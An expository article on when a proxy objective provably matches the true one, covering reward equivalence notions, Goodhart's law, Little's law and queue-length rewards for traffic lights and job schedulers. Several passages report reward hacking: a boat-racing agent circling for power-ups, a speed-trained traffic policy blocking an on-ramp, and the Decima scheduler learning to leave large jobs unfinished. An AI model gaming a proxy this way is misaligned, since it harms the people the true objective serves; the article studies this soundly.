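# When optimizing a proxy objective is provably the same as optimizing the true one

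## What it means for a proxy to be equivalent to the true objective

A proxy objective is a quantity that people measure and optimize in place of one they care about but cannot observe well. For example, the manager of a walk-in clinic may want patients to wait as little as possible but have no record of when each one arrives. She can count the people in the room at any moment, so she tries to keep that count low instead. This works because of Little's law, a theorem about queues. It states that, for a fixed arrival rate, the average number of people present rises and falls with the average time each person stays.

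A traffic authority that wants short commutes may maximize average speed, and companies train chatbots on a learned estimate of what human raters like. Few such proxies come with a proof that improving the proxy also improves the true objective, so people usually rely on experience and hope. Anyone who wants a proof must first decide what it should establish, because a proxy can agree with the true objective in several ways, some much weaker than they sound.

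### States, policies and returns

Most of the theory uses the language of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to act. Its basic model is the Markov decision process. At each step the process is in some state s, the decision maker takes an action a, and the next state follows with a probability that depends only on s and a. A transition function lists those probabilities, and a reward function R gives a number for every pair of state and action. A policy π is a rule that fixes, for each state, which action to take or with what probability to take it. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, shrinks later rewards, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times its face value. The return of a policy is the expected sum of its discounted rewards:

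J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Everything in the model apart from the reward (states, actions, transition function, starting state, discount factor) makes up the environment.

A second way of writing the return matters more for comparing rewards. Let F^π(s, a) be the visit count of the pair (s, a): how often, in expectation and after discounting, policy π takes action a in state s. Then

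J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F^π(s, a) = ⟨R, F^π⟩,

the inner product of the reward and the visit counts.

A smaller version of the clinic has two states, crowded with 8 people in the room and calm with 2. Each step lasts an hour, γ = 0.9, and the reward is minus the number of people present. With one doctor on duty, the room stays crowded forever, so the policy "always one doctor" has a visit count of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 for the pair (crowded, one doctor), and its return is 10 × (−8) = −80. A second doctor clears the room in the first hour and keeps it calm from then on, so "always two doctors" has visit counts of 1 for (crowded, two doctors) and 9 for (calm, two doctors), and its return is 1 × (−8) + 9 × (−2) = −26.

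The visit counts depend on the policy and the environment but not on the reward, so replacing the true reward with a proxy changes only the weights on the counts. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) multiply the counts by 1 − γ so that they add up to 1. The return then becomes an average reward per step, here −2.6 instead of −26, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

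### Six senses of "equivalent"

Fix an environment and a set of policies. From strongest to weakest, roughly, a proxy can match the true objective in the following senses.

1. Same return up to scale and constant: J_proxy(π) = a · J_true(π) + b for every policy in the set, with a > 0. Celsius and Fahrenheit stand in this relation.
2. Same order: the two returns put all the policies in the same order, ties included. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, reserve the word "equivalent" for this case.
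3. Same best policy: the policies with the highest proxy return are exactly those with the highest true return.
4. No strict reversal: no two policies exist of which one is strictly better on the proxy and the other strictly better on the true objective. Such a pair of rewards is unhackable. A tie on one side may face a strict preference on the other.
5. Bounded regret: the true return lost by following the proxy's best policy, and not the truly best one, stays below a stated amount.
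6. Correlation on past data: high values of the proxy have tended to go with high values of the true objective in the cases on record.

If a proxy matches the true objective up to a positive scale factor and an added constant, the two rank policies in the same order. Having the same order implies that they share the same best policy and that they never rank two policies in strictly opposite ways. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that sharing the best policy does not imply having the same order, since two rewards can have the same optimal policies and rank all the others differently.

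Further down the list, each condition no longer implies the next. Two objectives can share a best policy and still rank other policies in opposite orders. The absence of such reversals does not guarantee that a policy that is best on the proxy is also best on the true objective, because a proxy that gives every policy the same score has no reversals but gives no guidance. It does guarantee that, in a finite set, at least one policy is best on both measures, though others may tie with it on the proxy. It also rules out a negative correlation between the two returns under any probability distribution over the policies. If two policies are drawn independently from that distribution, the covariance is half the average product of their difference in true return and their difference in proxy return, and without a strict reversal that product is never negative. Correlation implies none of the other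 five conditions.

### Four policies, six proxies

The table uses invented numbers for the clinic to show the differences. The manager can keep the present rota, introduce appointments, add a second doctor at peak hours, or lock the waiting room so that patients queue on the pavement. Higher returns are better. The last column uses a stricter notion of loss, used by Skalse and Abate, which is the largest drop in true return that can result from switching from one policy to another whose proxy return is at least as high.

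| | Door locked | Present rota | Appointments | Second doctor | True return lost at the proxy's best | Largest loss from a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True return | 0 | 4 | 9 | 10 | | |
| A: same up to scale and constant | 3 | 11 | 21 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| B: same order | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| C: same best policy | 6 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| D: no strict reversal | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | up to 6 | 6 |
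| E: small regret | 0 | 4 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| F: correlation on past data | 12 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Proxy C is harmless only for someone who is sure to find its best policy. A manager who settles for its second-best policy locks the door. This matters in reinforcement learning, where training often stops at a policy that is good but not optimal. This is why Skalse and colleagues assume nothing about the path optimization takes and ask whether any improvement on the proxy could make things worse on the true objective. But how strong a sense of equivalence is needed depends on the use. Skalse and Abate observe that a designer who wants a reward only to compute an optimal policy needs no more than C offers.

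Strictly improving proxy D never lowers the true objective, but three policies tie for the highest score, so a manager who picks among them at random may end up with the rota she already has. Proxy E is highest for the wrong policy and strictly reverses the true order of some policies, but optimizing it loses almost none of the true objective's value.

Regret measures distance from the best case. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that such a measure cannot distinguish a merely suboptimal result from a harmful one. The paper instead compares performance with a baseline, the value attained if nobody deploys the new decision maker. In the clinic, the baseline is the current rota, which has a value of 4. Maximizing proxy E gives a value 1 below that of the best policy but 5 above the baseline. A regret of 5 would still improve on the baseline,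 whereas the regret of 10 under proxy F leaves patients 4 points worse off than under the current rota.

Proxy F is the most worrying because it can correlate strongly with the true return in past data and still have the wrong maximum. Suppose the clinic has run the rota, the appointments and the second doctor for equal numbers of weeks and has never locked the door. The correlation between F and the true return is then 0.98, yet locking the door maximizes F and is the worst of the four policies. (F behaves here like a head count of the room, whereas Little's law applies to everyone who has arrived and not yet left, including people on the pavement.) If the locked door is included with the same weight as the other policies, the correlation drops to −0.16. Proxy C has the right maximum, but its correlation over the same four policies is only 0.27. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026)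 makes the general point that a positive correlation in a reference distribution does not establish that maximizing the proxy will maximize the target. The maximum depends on what each policy would bring about, which a correlation over past outcomes may not show.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

This problem is commonly called Goodhart's law. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) traces it to the economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policy makers used them for control. Marilyn Strathern later put it in the general terms most people now know: once people aim at a measure, it stops measuring well. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the law as a pattern in which optimizing the proxy first raises the true objective, then lowers it past the point where their correlation breaks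 down. This pattern is not universal, because a proxy that ranks options in the same order as the true objective never reaches such a point. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports results in which the outcome depends on the tails of the discrepancy between proxy and goal. As extreme errors become more common relative to extreme values of the goal, the correlation between proxy and goal among the highest-scoring options falls to zero, and with even heavier tails it turns negative.

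Reward hacking is the same failure in a particular learner, which gains on the proxy while it loses on the true objective. In a well-known case that Skalse and colleagues cite, a program playing a boat-racing game steered in circles to collect power-ups and ignored the track. They define a pair of rewards as hackable if the rewards rank any two policies in strictly opposite order, whether or not a learner would find those policies. By that definition, proxies C, E and F are all hackable.

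Laidlaw and colleagues think this is too strict to be useful and start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions the base policy visits, and they call the proxy hackable if optimizing it leads to a lower true return than the base policy's. With the present rota as the threshold, only the maximum of F falls below it. One of their tests used a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars moved among human drivers. The true reward was minus the total commute time and the proxy was average speed, and the two correlated under human-like driving. A policy trained on speed alone learned to block the on-ramp, which kept highway traffic moving freely while cars on the ramp stood still. The median true reward over five training runs fell from about −2,280 for the base policy to about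 −57,380.

### Relative to which policies, and which environment?

All of these definitions assume a fixed set of policies and a fixed environment. Over the three arrangements that the clinic has tried, proxy F gives returns of 4, 8 and 10, which put them in exactly the true order. The order is no longer correct once the locked door is added as an option.

Randomization can have the same effect. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that may clean any selection of three rooms, an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen produces no strict reversal among the eight possible selections. If the robot can also toss a coin to decide which rooms to clean, a strict reversal appears, even though the house and both rewards are unchanged. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward,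 while always cleaning the kitchen, and the bedroom only on heads, scores 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. Theorems about unhackable pairs show that very few such pairs exist once the set contains every randomized policy.

Whether a proxy agrees with the true objective also depends on the environment, which affects how often each policy visits each state. In the two-state clinic, suppose the true reward also subtracts 4 for every hour in which a second doctor works, which the head count leaves out. With the earlier visit counts, "always two doctors" has a true return of −26 − 40 = −66 and "always one doctor" has −80, so two doctors are better under both the proxy and the true objective. Now suppose a neighbouring practice closes, and the second doctor's chance of clearing a crowded room in any hour falls from 1 to 1/9. The two-doctor policy's visit counts shift from 1 crowded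 and 9 calm to 5 of each. Its proxy return falls to −50, which is still better than −80, but its true return falls to −90, which is worse. The proxy and the true objective now rank the two policies differently, although both rewards and the available policies are unchanged.

Skalse and Abate show this dependence in their notation by always writing "same order" with the transition function and the discount factor as subscripts. In their example, a reward that depends on the next state is averaged over the possible next states to give one that depends only on the current state and action. The two rewards agree on every policy under the transition function used for the averaging, but may disagree under another. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies the matching problem for a single reward: two transition models are exploitable if some policy is strictly better than another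 under the first model and strictly worse under the second. The two-doctor policy is an example, scoring −66 under the first model and −90 under the second, against a constant −80. Because the return is linear in the reward but not in the transition probabilities, the paper needs different proof methods from those that work for pairs of rewards.

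## Why counting a queue measures waiting

The clinic manager who counts the people in her waiting room can treat that count as a measure of waiting because of one equation:

L = λW

Here L is the time-average number of items in a system, λ is the rate at which items arrive, and W is the average time an item spends there. The items may be patients, cars at a toll booth or requests to a computer. If 10 patients an hour come to the clinic and stay half an hour on average, an average of 5 are present.

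Queueing theorists used this formula before anyone had proved it in general. Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, trace it to a 1954 article on priority queues, in which Alan Cobham assumed it, and to a 1958 book by Philip Morse. Morse found that it held in every model he solved and challenged readers to find a case where it fails. In 1961, John Little published a general proof that used the theory of stationary random processes. The simplest later proof uses only arithmetic.

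### One hour at the clinic

Let T be the length of a window that begins and ends with nobody in the system. Let n(t) be the number of people present at time t, N the number who arrive during the window, and A the area under the graph of n(t). Suppose the clinic opens at 9:00, four patients come, and all of them have left by 10:00.

| Patient | Arrives | Leaves | Stay (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
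| Ana | 9:05 | 9:25 | 20 |
| Ben | 9:10 | 9:40 | 30 |
| Cleo | 9:20 | 9:30 | 10 |
| Dev | 9:35 | 9:55 | 20 |

The stays add up to 80 minutes. A manager who knows no names and sees only how many people are in the room gets the same total. She sees one person for 5 minutes, two for 10, three for 5, two for 5, one for 5, two for 5 and one for 15, so the area is

A = 5 + 20 + 15 + 10 + 5 + 10 + 15 = 80 patient-minutes.

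The totals agree because every minute a patient spends in the room adds one person to the count for that minute and one minute to that patient's stay. Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, gives this as the physical reason why the law is true. The rest is division. The average number present is L = A/T = 80/60 ≈ 1.33, the arrival rate is λ = N/T = 4/60 per minute, and the average stay is W = A/N = 80/4 = 20 minutes. Therefore

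L = A/T = (N/T) · (A/N) = λW.

Little and Graves list two conditions for this result: the window starts and ends empty, and everyone who arrives also leaves. The equation is then exact for any number of arrivals, even one. It describes a completed record, so it measures waiting but does not forecast it. Unlike a law of physics, it needs no field test, because figures that violate it must contain a mistake. Bill Lovejoy, who studied hospital observation units at the University of Michigan, told Little that he uses the law to check hospital data, which are often inconsistent.

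### Windows that cut through a stay

Many hospital wards and data centres never empty, so Little extends the theorem to them by changing what counts as an arrival. Let S be the number of items seen during the window, including those already present when it opens. With λ = S/T and W = A/S, the same cancellation gives L = λW exactly, however many items are present when the window opens or closes.

But λ and W now have different meanings. Suppose the manager watches only from 9:15 to 9:45. Ana and Ben are already in the room, Cleo and Dev arrive, and Dev is still there at the end. The area is 55 patient-minutes and S is 4, so W is 13.75 minutes, the average time the four patients spent in the room during that half hour. It leaves out Ana and Ben's time there before 9:15 and Dev's time after 9:45. Little advises practitioners to check whether such a number is the one they need. It may well be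 for the owner of a wine cellar, since W is then the average time the bottles aged in the cellar during the period.

If the manager divides L by the rate of genuine arrivals, two in 30 minutes, she gets 27.5 minutes. Yet Cleo and Dev stayed only 15 minutes on average. The discrepancy is an edge effect. Let R₀ be the total time that those present at the start of the window still stay from that moment until they leave, even if they leave after the window closes. Let R₁ be the same total for those present at the end, counted from the end. Then

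L/λ − (average stay of the N arrivals) = (R₀ − R₁)/N,

which here is (35 − 10)/2 = 12.5 minutes. The error is large because the window is barely longer than a stay. Spread over 200 arrivals, the same 25 patient-minutes would shift the estimate by 7.5 seconds.

*Statistical Analysis with Little's Law* (2013) notes that data from real systems always cover a finite interval, so they can't give long-run limits or steady-state means. Using data from a call centre, it shows how to estimate and remove the bias from the edges of the interval, and how to put confidence intervals around the result. *Estimating Waiting Times with the Time-Varying Little's Law* (Kim and Whitt, 2013) uses a time-varying form of the law for arrival rates that drift.

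A longer window does not help much if the items that remain keep getting older. Little and Graves imagine a shop that always stocks 100 dolls and sells about two a week, which suggests an average stay of 50 weeks. One new doll in ten has a mauve hat, and customers dislike mauve so much that only about one of these dolls sells every two years. After five years, half the stock is mauve. The dolls that sell have stayed less than 50 weeks, while the mauve ones remain in stock. The stock is still 100 dolls, and L/λ is still 50 weeks. For systems that never empty, Little and Graves therefore require both the number of items and their average age to be roughly the same at the start and end of the window, but a manager who watches only the count cannot check the age.

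### Long runs and steady states

Queueing theorists usually remove the effects of the window's edges by letting the window grow without limit. One version of Little's law applies to a single history of arrivals and departures, called a sample path. Wolff (2011), in *Little's Law and Related Results*, proves that if the arrival rate and the average stay converge to finite limits λ and W, then the average number present converges to λW.

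His proof traps the area between two sums:

total stays of those who have left by T ≤ area up to T ≤ total stays of those who have arrived by T.

After division by T, the sum on the right tends to λW. The sum on the left has the same limit if the people still present at time T account for a vanishing share of the total. They do, because when the average stay converges, the stay of the nth arrival becomes negligible compared with the time of that arrival. So for any small ε > 0, all but finitely many of those who arrive before T/(1 + ε) have left by T. The left-hand sum divided by T is then at least λW/(1 + ε) in the limit. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, both sums divided by T tend to λW.

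This works even if the system never empties. In Wolff's example, a customer arrives every 2 minutes and needs 3 minutes with one of two servers. After the first arrival, somebody is always present, and L is ½ × 3 = 1.5.

The theorem assumes that the average stay converges to a long-run value W, but a convergent head count does not guarantee this. Wolff cites cases in which the average number present and the arrival rate both converge while the average stay keeps oscillating.

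The stationary version replaces averages along one history with expected values: E(N) = λE(W), where N is now the number present at an arbitrary moment and W is the stay of a typical arrival. It requires that the joint probabilities of arrivals and stays do not change over time. *Mixed Polling with Rerouting and Applications* (2013) notes that it does not require ergodicity, the property that one long history reproduces the expected values. If a coin toss on opening day decided whether a clinic would be busy or quiet forever, the law would still hold for the expected values, even though the averages along either history would differ from them.

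| Version | What the averages cover | Conditions | Meaning of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite window, empty at both ends | One observed window | Nobody present at the start or end, nobody lost | Average complete stay |
| Finite window, any ends | One observed window | Items present at the start count as arrivals | Average time spent inside the window |
| Long-run | One endless history | Arrival rate and average stay have finite limits | Long-run average stay |
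| Stationary | All possible histories | Probabilities constant over time | Expected stay of a typical arrival |

### Order, classes and counting rules

The finite-window proof assumes nothing about how the patients arrived. Little and Graves illustrate this with a supermarket that opens at 7 a.m. and closes at 11 p.m. Different kinds of customers come at different hours and shop at different speeds, so the store is never in a steady state, yet the law holds exactly every day. The number of servers, the distribution of service times and the order of service don't matter either. For example, Cleo arrived at the clinic after Ben and left before him. If they had swapped departure times, each would have stayed 20 minutes, and the average over all four patients would still have been 20.

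The order of service can still affect how long people wait. Wolff notes that serving the shortest jobs first usually reduces both the queue and the average delay, and the equation holds before and after the change. He also describes how American banks replaced separate queues for each teller with a single queue. If service times are independent and identically distributed, and customers switch to any teller who becomes idle, the number of customers present has the same probability distribution under both arrangements. L and λ are therefore unchanged, and so is W. The single queue does reduce the variance of the delays, which neither L nor W measures.

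The law also holds for each class of item separately. If class k has arrival rate λk and average stay Wk, then Lk = λkWk, and adding up the classes gives L = λW with

W = Σ (λk/λ) Wk.

In a maternity ward that Little and Graves describe, five mothers arrive per day. Nine in ten stay 2 days and the rest stay 7 days on average. The short stays contribute 4.5 × 2 = 9 mothers to the average number present and the long ones 0.5 × 7 = 3.5, for a total of 12.5 and an average stay of 2.5 days. A plain head count weights each class's average stay by how often its members arrive. A manager who thinks an urgent patient's minute matters more can give urgent patients more weight in the count. Little describes a generalization that covers this case, H = λG, where H is the time average of the weighted count and G is the average weighted time per item.

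All three quantities must refer to the same stream of items. Suppose 10 patients arrive per hour, 6 of them find the doctor busy, and those 6 wait 10 minutes on average. The average number waiting is 6 per hour × 1/6 hour = 1. Dividing this by 10 per hour gives 6 minutes, the average wait over all patients, while dividing it by 6 per hour gives 10 minutes, the average over only those who waited.

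Similar mismatches arise when a computer reads the count only at fixed time steps. Several articles concluded that the law fails for some systems of this kind. *Classification of Discrete-Time Queues* (El-Taha, 2025) shows that in such cases the analyst has calculated L by one counting convention and W by another. For example, in a single-server queue with a 0.3 chance of an arrival at each step and a 0.5 chance that a service in progress ends at each step, the average stay is 3.5 steps. A count taken just after departures and just before arrivals averages 0.75, which gives an estimate for W of only 0.75/0.3 = 2.5 steps, because the count misses one step of every stay. Despite this error, the ranking of policies is unaffected if they all have the same arrival rate and the count misses the same single step per item under each.

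### From an identity to a choice between policies

So far, the law relates three numbers within one system. It becomes a statement about control only with a further premise, namely that every policy under comparison faces the same arrival rate. In that case, for any two policies,

L(π₁) − L(π₂) = λ · [W(π₁) − W(π₂)],

and lowering L is the same act as lowering W. If the true objective is −W and the proxy is −L, the proxy is the true objective multiplied by the positive constant λ. This is the strongest of the six senses of equivalence, and it lets the manager convert the size of an improvement as well as rank the policies. At 10 arrivals per hour, a policy that reduces the average number present by one saves each patient 6 minutes on average.

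Little remarks, in discussing inventory, that if λ is fixed in advance, the only way to reduce L is to reduce W. The premise is reasonable in a hospital emergency department, where, as he notes, managers do not ordinarily control arrivals. In a factory, managers often decide when to release work, so they can influence λ. If a policy can change λ, for example by turning patients away, L may fall while W rises.

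Even with a fixed list of patients, λ can change if the length of the window depends on the policy. Suppose the clinic closes five minutes after the last patient leaves, and Dev stays until 10:55 under a slower policy. The four stays then total 140 minutes over a two-hour day. W rises from 20 to 35 minutes, but L falls from 1.33 to 1.17 because the last hour has only one person in the room. With the same four arrivals spread over a longer day, λ falls from 4 per hour to 2. The manager can avoid this mistake by comparing total patient-minutes, since A = N · W and N is the same under both policies. If people are already present when the window opens, S includes the backlog, so the policies must also start with the same number of people for the comparison to be fair.

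### Comparing schedulers by experiment

When λ is known, statisticians can estimate L either by averaging the count directly or by using the law to calculate it from observed stays. Glynn and Whitt (1989) found in *Indirect Estimation via L = λW* that the calculation is more efficient if stays are negatively correlated with the gaps between arrivals.

Jia, Johari and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentation for Different Scheduling Policies on Queues*, use the law to find out which of two policies is better. They consider a data centre in which a dispatcher sends each incoming task to one of many servers. Under the "power-of-d" policy, the dispatcher picks d servers at random and sends the task to the one with the shortest queue. They ask how much the average response time (waiting plus service) would change if every task used d = 2 instead of d = 3. They prove that this change equals the change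 in average queue length per server, including tasks in service, divided by the arrival rate per server. To prove it, they apply Little's law to the steady state under each policy and subtract, which works because the arrival rate λ is the same under both.

Assigning each task to one of the two policies at random and comparing average response times understates the difference between the policies, because all the tasks share the same servers. Tasks under the worse policy benefit from the balance that the better policy maintains, and tasks under the better policy suffer from the imbalance that the worse one creates. An earlier method, the Differences-in-Q estimator, removes much of this bias by adding up the costs of several hundred tasks that follow each assignment, but it is very noisy.

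Jia and colleagues calculate these sums twice, once from response times and once from queue lengths divided by λ. By Little's law, both versions estimate the same effect, and so does any mixture of them whose weights add up to 1. The experimenter can therefore choose the weights that minimize the variance. They tested this in simulations with 20 servers, an average service time of 1 and 100 runs per setting. The table shows average estimates, with standard deviations in brackets. A positive effect means that d = 2 is slower.

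| Arrivals per server | True effect | Simple comparison | From queue lengths | From response times | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.252 | 0.208 | 0.253 (0.040) | 0.251 (0.021) | 0.249 (0.009) |
| 0.9 | 0.566 | 0.316 | 0.465 (0.152) | 0.481 (0.121) | 0.540 (0.042) |
| 0.95 | 0.797 | 0.360 | 0.435 (0.351) | 0.471 (0.315) | 0.737 (0.115) |
| 0.9 + 0.15 sin(t) | 0.561 | 0.316 | 0.465 (0.134) | 0.482 (0.108) | 0.547 (0.044) |
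| 0.8, with delays | 0.023 | −0.079 | −0.117 (0.091) | −0.041 (0.052) | 0.039 (0.026) |
| 0.95, with delays | 0.466 | 0.026 | 0.131 (0.303) | 0.167 (0.271) | 0.660 (0.169) |

At the lowest load, the estimates from queue lengths and response times are nearly equal to each other and to the true value. At heavier loads, both are too low because the sums stop before capturing all the later effects. Making the sums more than three times as long at a load of 0.9 raised the two estimates to 0.557 and 0.556, but also made the mixture noisier. The mixture does better with short sums partly because it gives the response-time estimate a weight greater than 1. Since that estimate approaches the true value faster, the mixture extrapolates beyond both estimates, an effect unrelated to Little's law.

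The "response times" are estimates derived from counts. A task's real response time is unknown until the task leaves, so the estimate is the number of tasks ahead of it plus one, divided by the server's speed.

They also tried a switchback design, which alternates the whole system between the two policies, with arrivals that rise and fall periodically. With blocks of 100 time units, the design gave an estimate of 0.499 with a standard deviation of only 0.007. Its mean squared error was 0.004, compared with 0.002 for the mixture.

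The delays in the last two rows are the time servers take to report their queue lengths to the dispatcher. Asking three servers takes longer on average than asking two, and at light loads this outweighs the benefit of better balance. At a load of 0.8, d = 3 is still slightly faster, but the simple comparison and the separate estimates from queue lengths and response times all wrongly indicate that d = 2 is faster. Only the mixture has the right sign on average. At a load of 0.95, the mixture overestimates the true effect by about 40 percent, but the other three have larger errors.

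## Queue length as a reward for traffic lights and job schedulers

Jia and colleagues compared two existing dispatching policies. A traffic light or a computing cluster can follow far more policies than anyone could list, so some engineers use reinforcement learning to search for a good one. Reinforcement learning works best with a reward every few seconds, which travel time cannot provide.

### Why travel time makes a poor reward

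*A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) defines a vehicle's travel time as the time between its entering and leaving the system. This number is unknown until the trip ends, and by then the lights may have changed many times, so it is hard to tell which change delayed the car. According to *Back to Basics* (Kanis, Samson and colleagues, 2021), average travel time is available only at the end of a simulation run and is generally hard to obtain outside a simulator. Travel time also depends on things the lights do not control, such as how fast drivers would go on an empty road.

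Engineers therefore rewarded what they could measure immediately, often combining several quantities. One early controller combined delay and waiting time with penalties for jams, emergencies and flickering lights. In *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2019) object that optimizing such a mixture is not guaranteed to minimize travel time, and that small changes in its weights can change the result dramatically. They instead use the negative of the number of vehicles queueing at the junction as the reward, and prove that maximizing it leads to the same optimum as minimizing travel time.

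### The proof

N vehicles pass through one junction, the first arriving at time 0 and the last leaving at time τ. The reward for second t is −Σⱼ q(t, j), where q(t, j) is the number of vehicles waiting in lane j during that second. Because the period is finite, the rewards can be summed without discounting (γ = 1). The proof counts the same waiting time in two ways.

1. For vehicle i and second t, let e(t, i) be 1 if the vehicle is waiting and 0 if it is moving, has not arrived yet or has already left. Each 1 is a "waiting event".
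2. In any second, there are as many waiting events as queueing vehicles: Σᵢ e(t, i) = Σⱼ q(t, j).
3. Over the whole period, the waiting events add up to E = Σₜ Σⱼ q(t, j) = τq̄, where q̄ is the average number of vehicles queueing.
4. The waiting events of a single vehicle add up to its delay Dᵢ, so the delays of all N vehicles also add up to E.
5. A vehicle's travel time is its delay plus l/μ, the time it would need on an empty road without a signal, where l is the length of the road and μ the free-flow speed.
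6. The average travel time is therefore T̄ = E/N + l/μ = τq̄/N + l/μ.

Suppose three cars drive up a 300-metre road at 10 metres per second and wait 12, 6 and 0 seconds at the light. The last car clears the junction after 60 seconds. The cars wait 18 seconds in total, so the average queue length q̄ is 18/60 = 0.3, and the formula gives an average travel time of 60 × 0.3/3 + 30 = 36 seconds. The three trips took 42, 36 and 30 seconds, which also average 36.

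The clinic manager's 80 patient-minutes were calculated using the same argument. N/τ is the arrival rate, so τq̄/N is the average wait by Little's law. Zheng and colleagues call travel time "proportional" to queue length, which is slightly loose because of the added constant l/μ, but the constant doesn't change which controller is best. The controller's return is −E, and the true objective −T̄ equals that return divided by N, minus l/μ. With N, l and μ fixed, the two differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant, which is the strongest of the six senses of equivalence. The proof simplifies the traffic, for example by treating every car as either stopped or moving at full speed.

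### The tests of 2019

Zheng and colleagues called their controller LIT and tested it in SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator. At each step, LIT either keeps the current phase (the combination of green and red lights) or moves to the next one in a fixed order. It observes only the phase and the number of vehicles in each lane. A neural network estimates the return of each action.

The steady-traffic simulation used a four-way junction with 300-metre approaches and 550 vehicles per lane per hour. Webster's formula gives the best cycle length for traffic lights when vehicles arrive at a uniform rate. LIT came very close to the formula's result without being given the formula, and needed half as many training iterations as IntelliLight, the best learning controller until then.

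They then varied the reward but kept the controller's observations the same. Average travel time was 31.66 seconds with queue length as the reward and 105.57 seconds with delay. Adding queue length to delay reduced the average to 40.02 seconds. Using average waiting time as the reward, alone or combined with queue length, gave travel times of about 35 to 37 seconds.

The result for delay is odd because, in the proof, the vehicles' delays add up to the same total as the queue lengths. The experiment presumably measured delay differently. Using the number of vehicles on the approach, moving or waiting, as the reward gave 33.21 seconds. By Little's law, this count should be at least as good a proxy as the queue, since it also includes the time cars spend crawling or driving freely. The paper reports no spread between training runs, so the 1.5-second difference may be chance.

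The tests on recorded traffic used data from two unnamed Chinese cities and from four successive junctions on Lankershim Boulevard in Los Angeles. The table shows average travel times in seconds for Los Angeles, first with each junction simulated alone and then with all four connected.

| Controller | Junction 1 | Junction 2 | Junction 3 | Junction 4 | All four connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
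| Fixed timing, 30 seconds per phase | 350 | 346 | 376 | 238 | 683 |
| Webster's formula | 248 | 119 | 135 | 130 | 831 |
| Switch when enough cars wait | 134 | 96 | 79 | 100 | 1,711 |
| DRL (learned, mixed reward) | 188 | 189 | 174 | 260 | 1,630 |
| IntelliLight (learned, mixed reward) | 90 | 90 | 85 | 91 | 375 |
| LIT (learned, queue length) | 42 | 62 | 69 | 76 | 127 |

LIT was also the fastest at every junction in the two Chinese cities. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the reward, because IntelliLight and DRL also received more complicated descriptions of the traffic, including images, which can slow learning. The proof does not cover the results in the last column, because it applies to a single junction whose arrivals do not depend on the lights. On a connected road, each light determines when cars reach the next one. LIT also had to keep learning to perform well. A copy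 that stopped learning after one day ended in a jam the next day.

### Charging a scheduler for unfinished jobs

*Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2018) uses the same reward for a queue of computing jobs. It presents Decima, a program that decides which jobs a cluster's machines work on and how many machines each job gets. Its objective is to minimize the average time from a job's arrival to its completion. Each job consists of stages, some of which cannot start until others have finished.

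Decima acts whenever something happens, such as the arrival of a job or the end of a stage, so its decisions come at irregular intervals. After the kth decision, at time t_k, it receives the reward

r_k = −(t_k − t_{k−1}) · J_k,

where J_k is the number of jobs in the system since the previous decision. If four jobs are present for 3 seconds and then two jobs for 10 seconds, the penalties are 12 and 20. Without the factor for elapsed time they would be 4 and 2, and the short interval would count for more than the long one. With it, the penalties add up to the area under the graph of the job count. Decima minimizes the expected value of that area divided by the length of the run, which is the average number of jobs present, and Mao and colleagues cite Little's law to conclude that this also minimizes the average completion time.

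Kanis and colleagues needed a similar correction for traffic lights. Their controller makes no decisions during the five seconds of yellow light, when it can't change anything, but its next reward includes the queue lengths from those seconds.

Although the proxy was correct, training Decima on it raised two difficulties. The first was that training runs in episodes of limited length, and Decima incurs no further penalty for unfinished jobs once an episode ends. A large job that cannot finish in time adds the same penalty whether or not the cluster works on it, so the best strategy is to finish small jobs and leave the large ones. When episodes ended at a predictable time, Decima learned this strategy, which left some jobs waiting indefinitely in continuous operation. Mao and colleagues therefore drew the length of each episode from an exponential distribution. Under that distribution, the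 expected time remaining is the same however long an episode has already lasted, so Decima cannot predict when it will end.

The other difficulty was chance, because a burst of large jobs just after a decision raises the penalties however good the decision was. Mao and colleagues replayed the same sequence of arrivals in several episodes and judged each decision against the average result for that sequence. Any difference in the job count then comes from the scheduler's behaviour, not the arrivals. At loads above 75 percent, this halved the trained scheduler's average completion time.

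Tests on a real cluster of 25 machines compared Decima with seven hand-written rules for scheduling standard database queries. When 20 jobs arrived together, Decima's average completion time was 21 percent below that of the best rule, which was tuned for each experiment and gives each job a share of the machines according to its size. When 1,000 jobs arrived one after another at a load of about 85 percent, that rule was the only one tested that could keep up, and Decima's average was 29 percent lower. In simulations based on records from the Chinese company Alibaba, Decima's advantage over the best competitor was 32 percent. These figures measure the whole design, including the neural network and the choice of how many machines to give each job, so they don't show how much the reward contributed.

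### A correct reward may be hard to learn from

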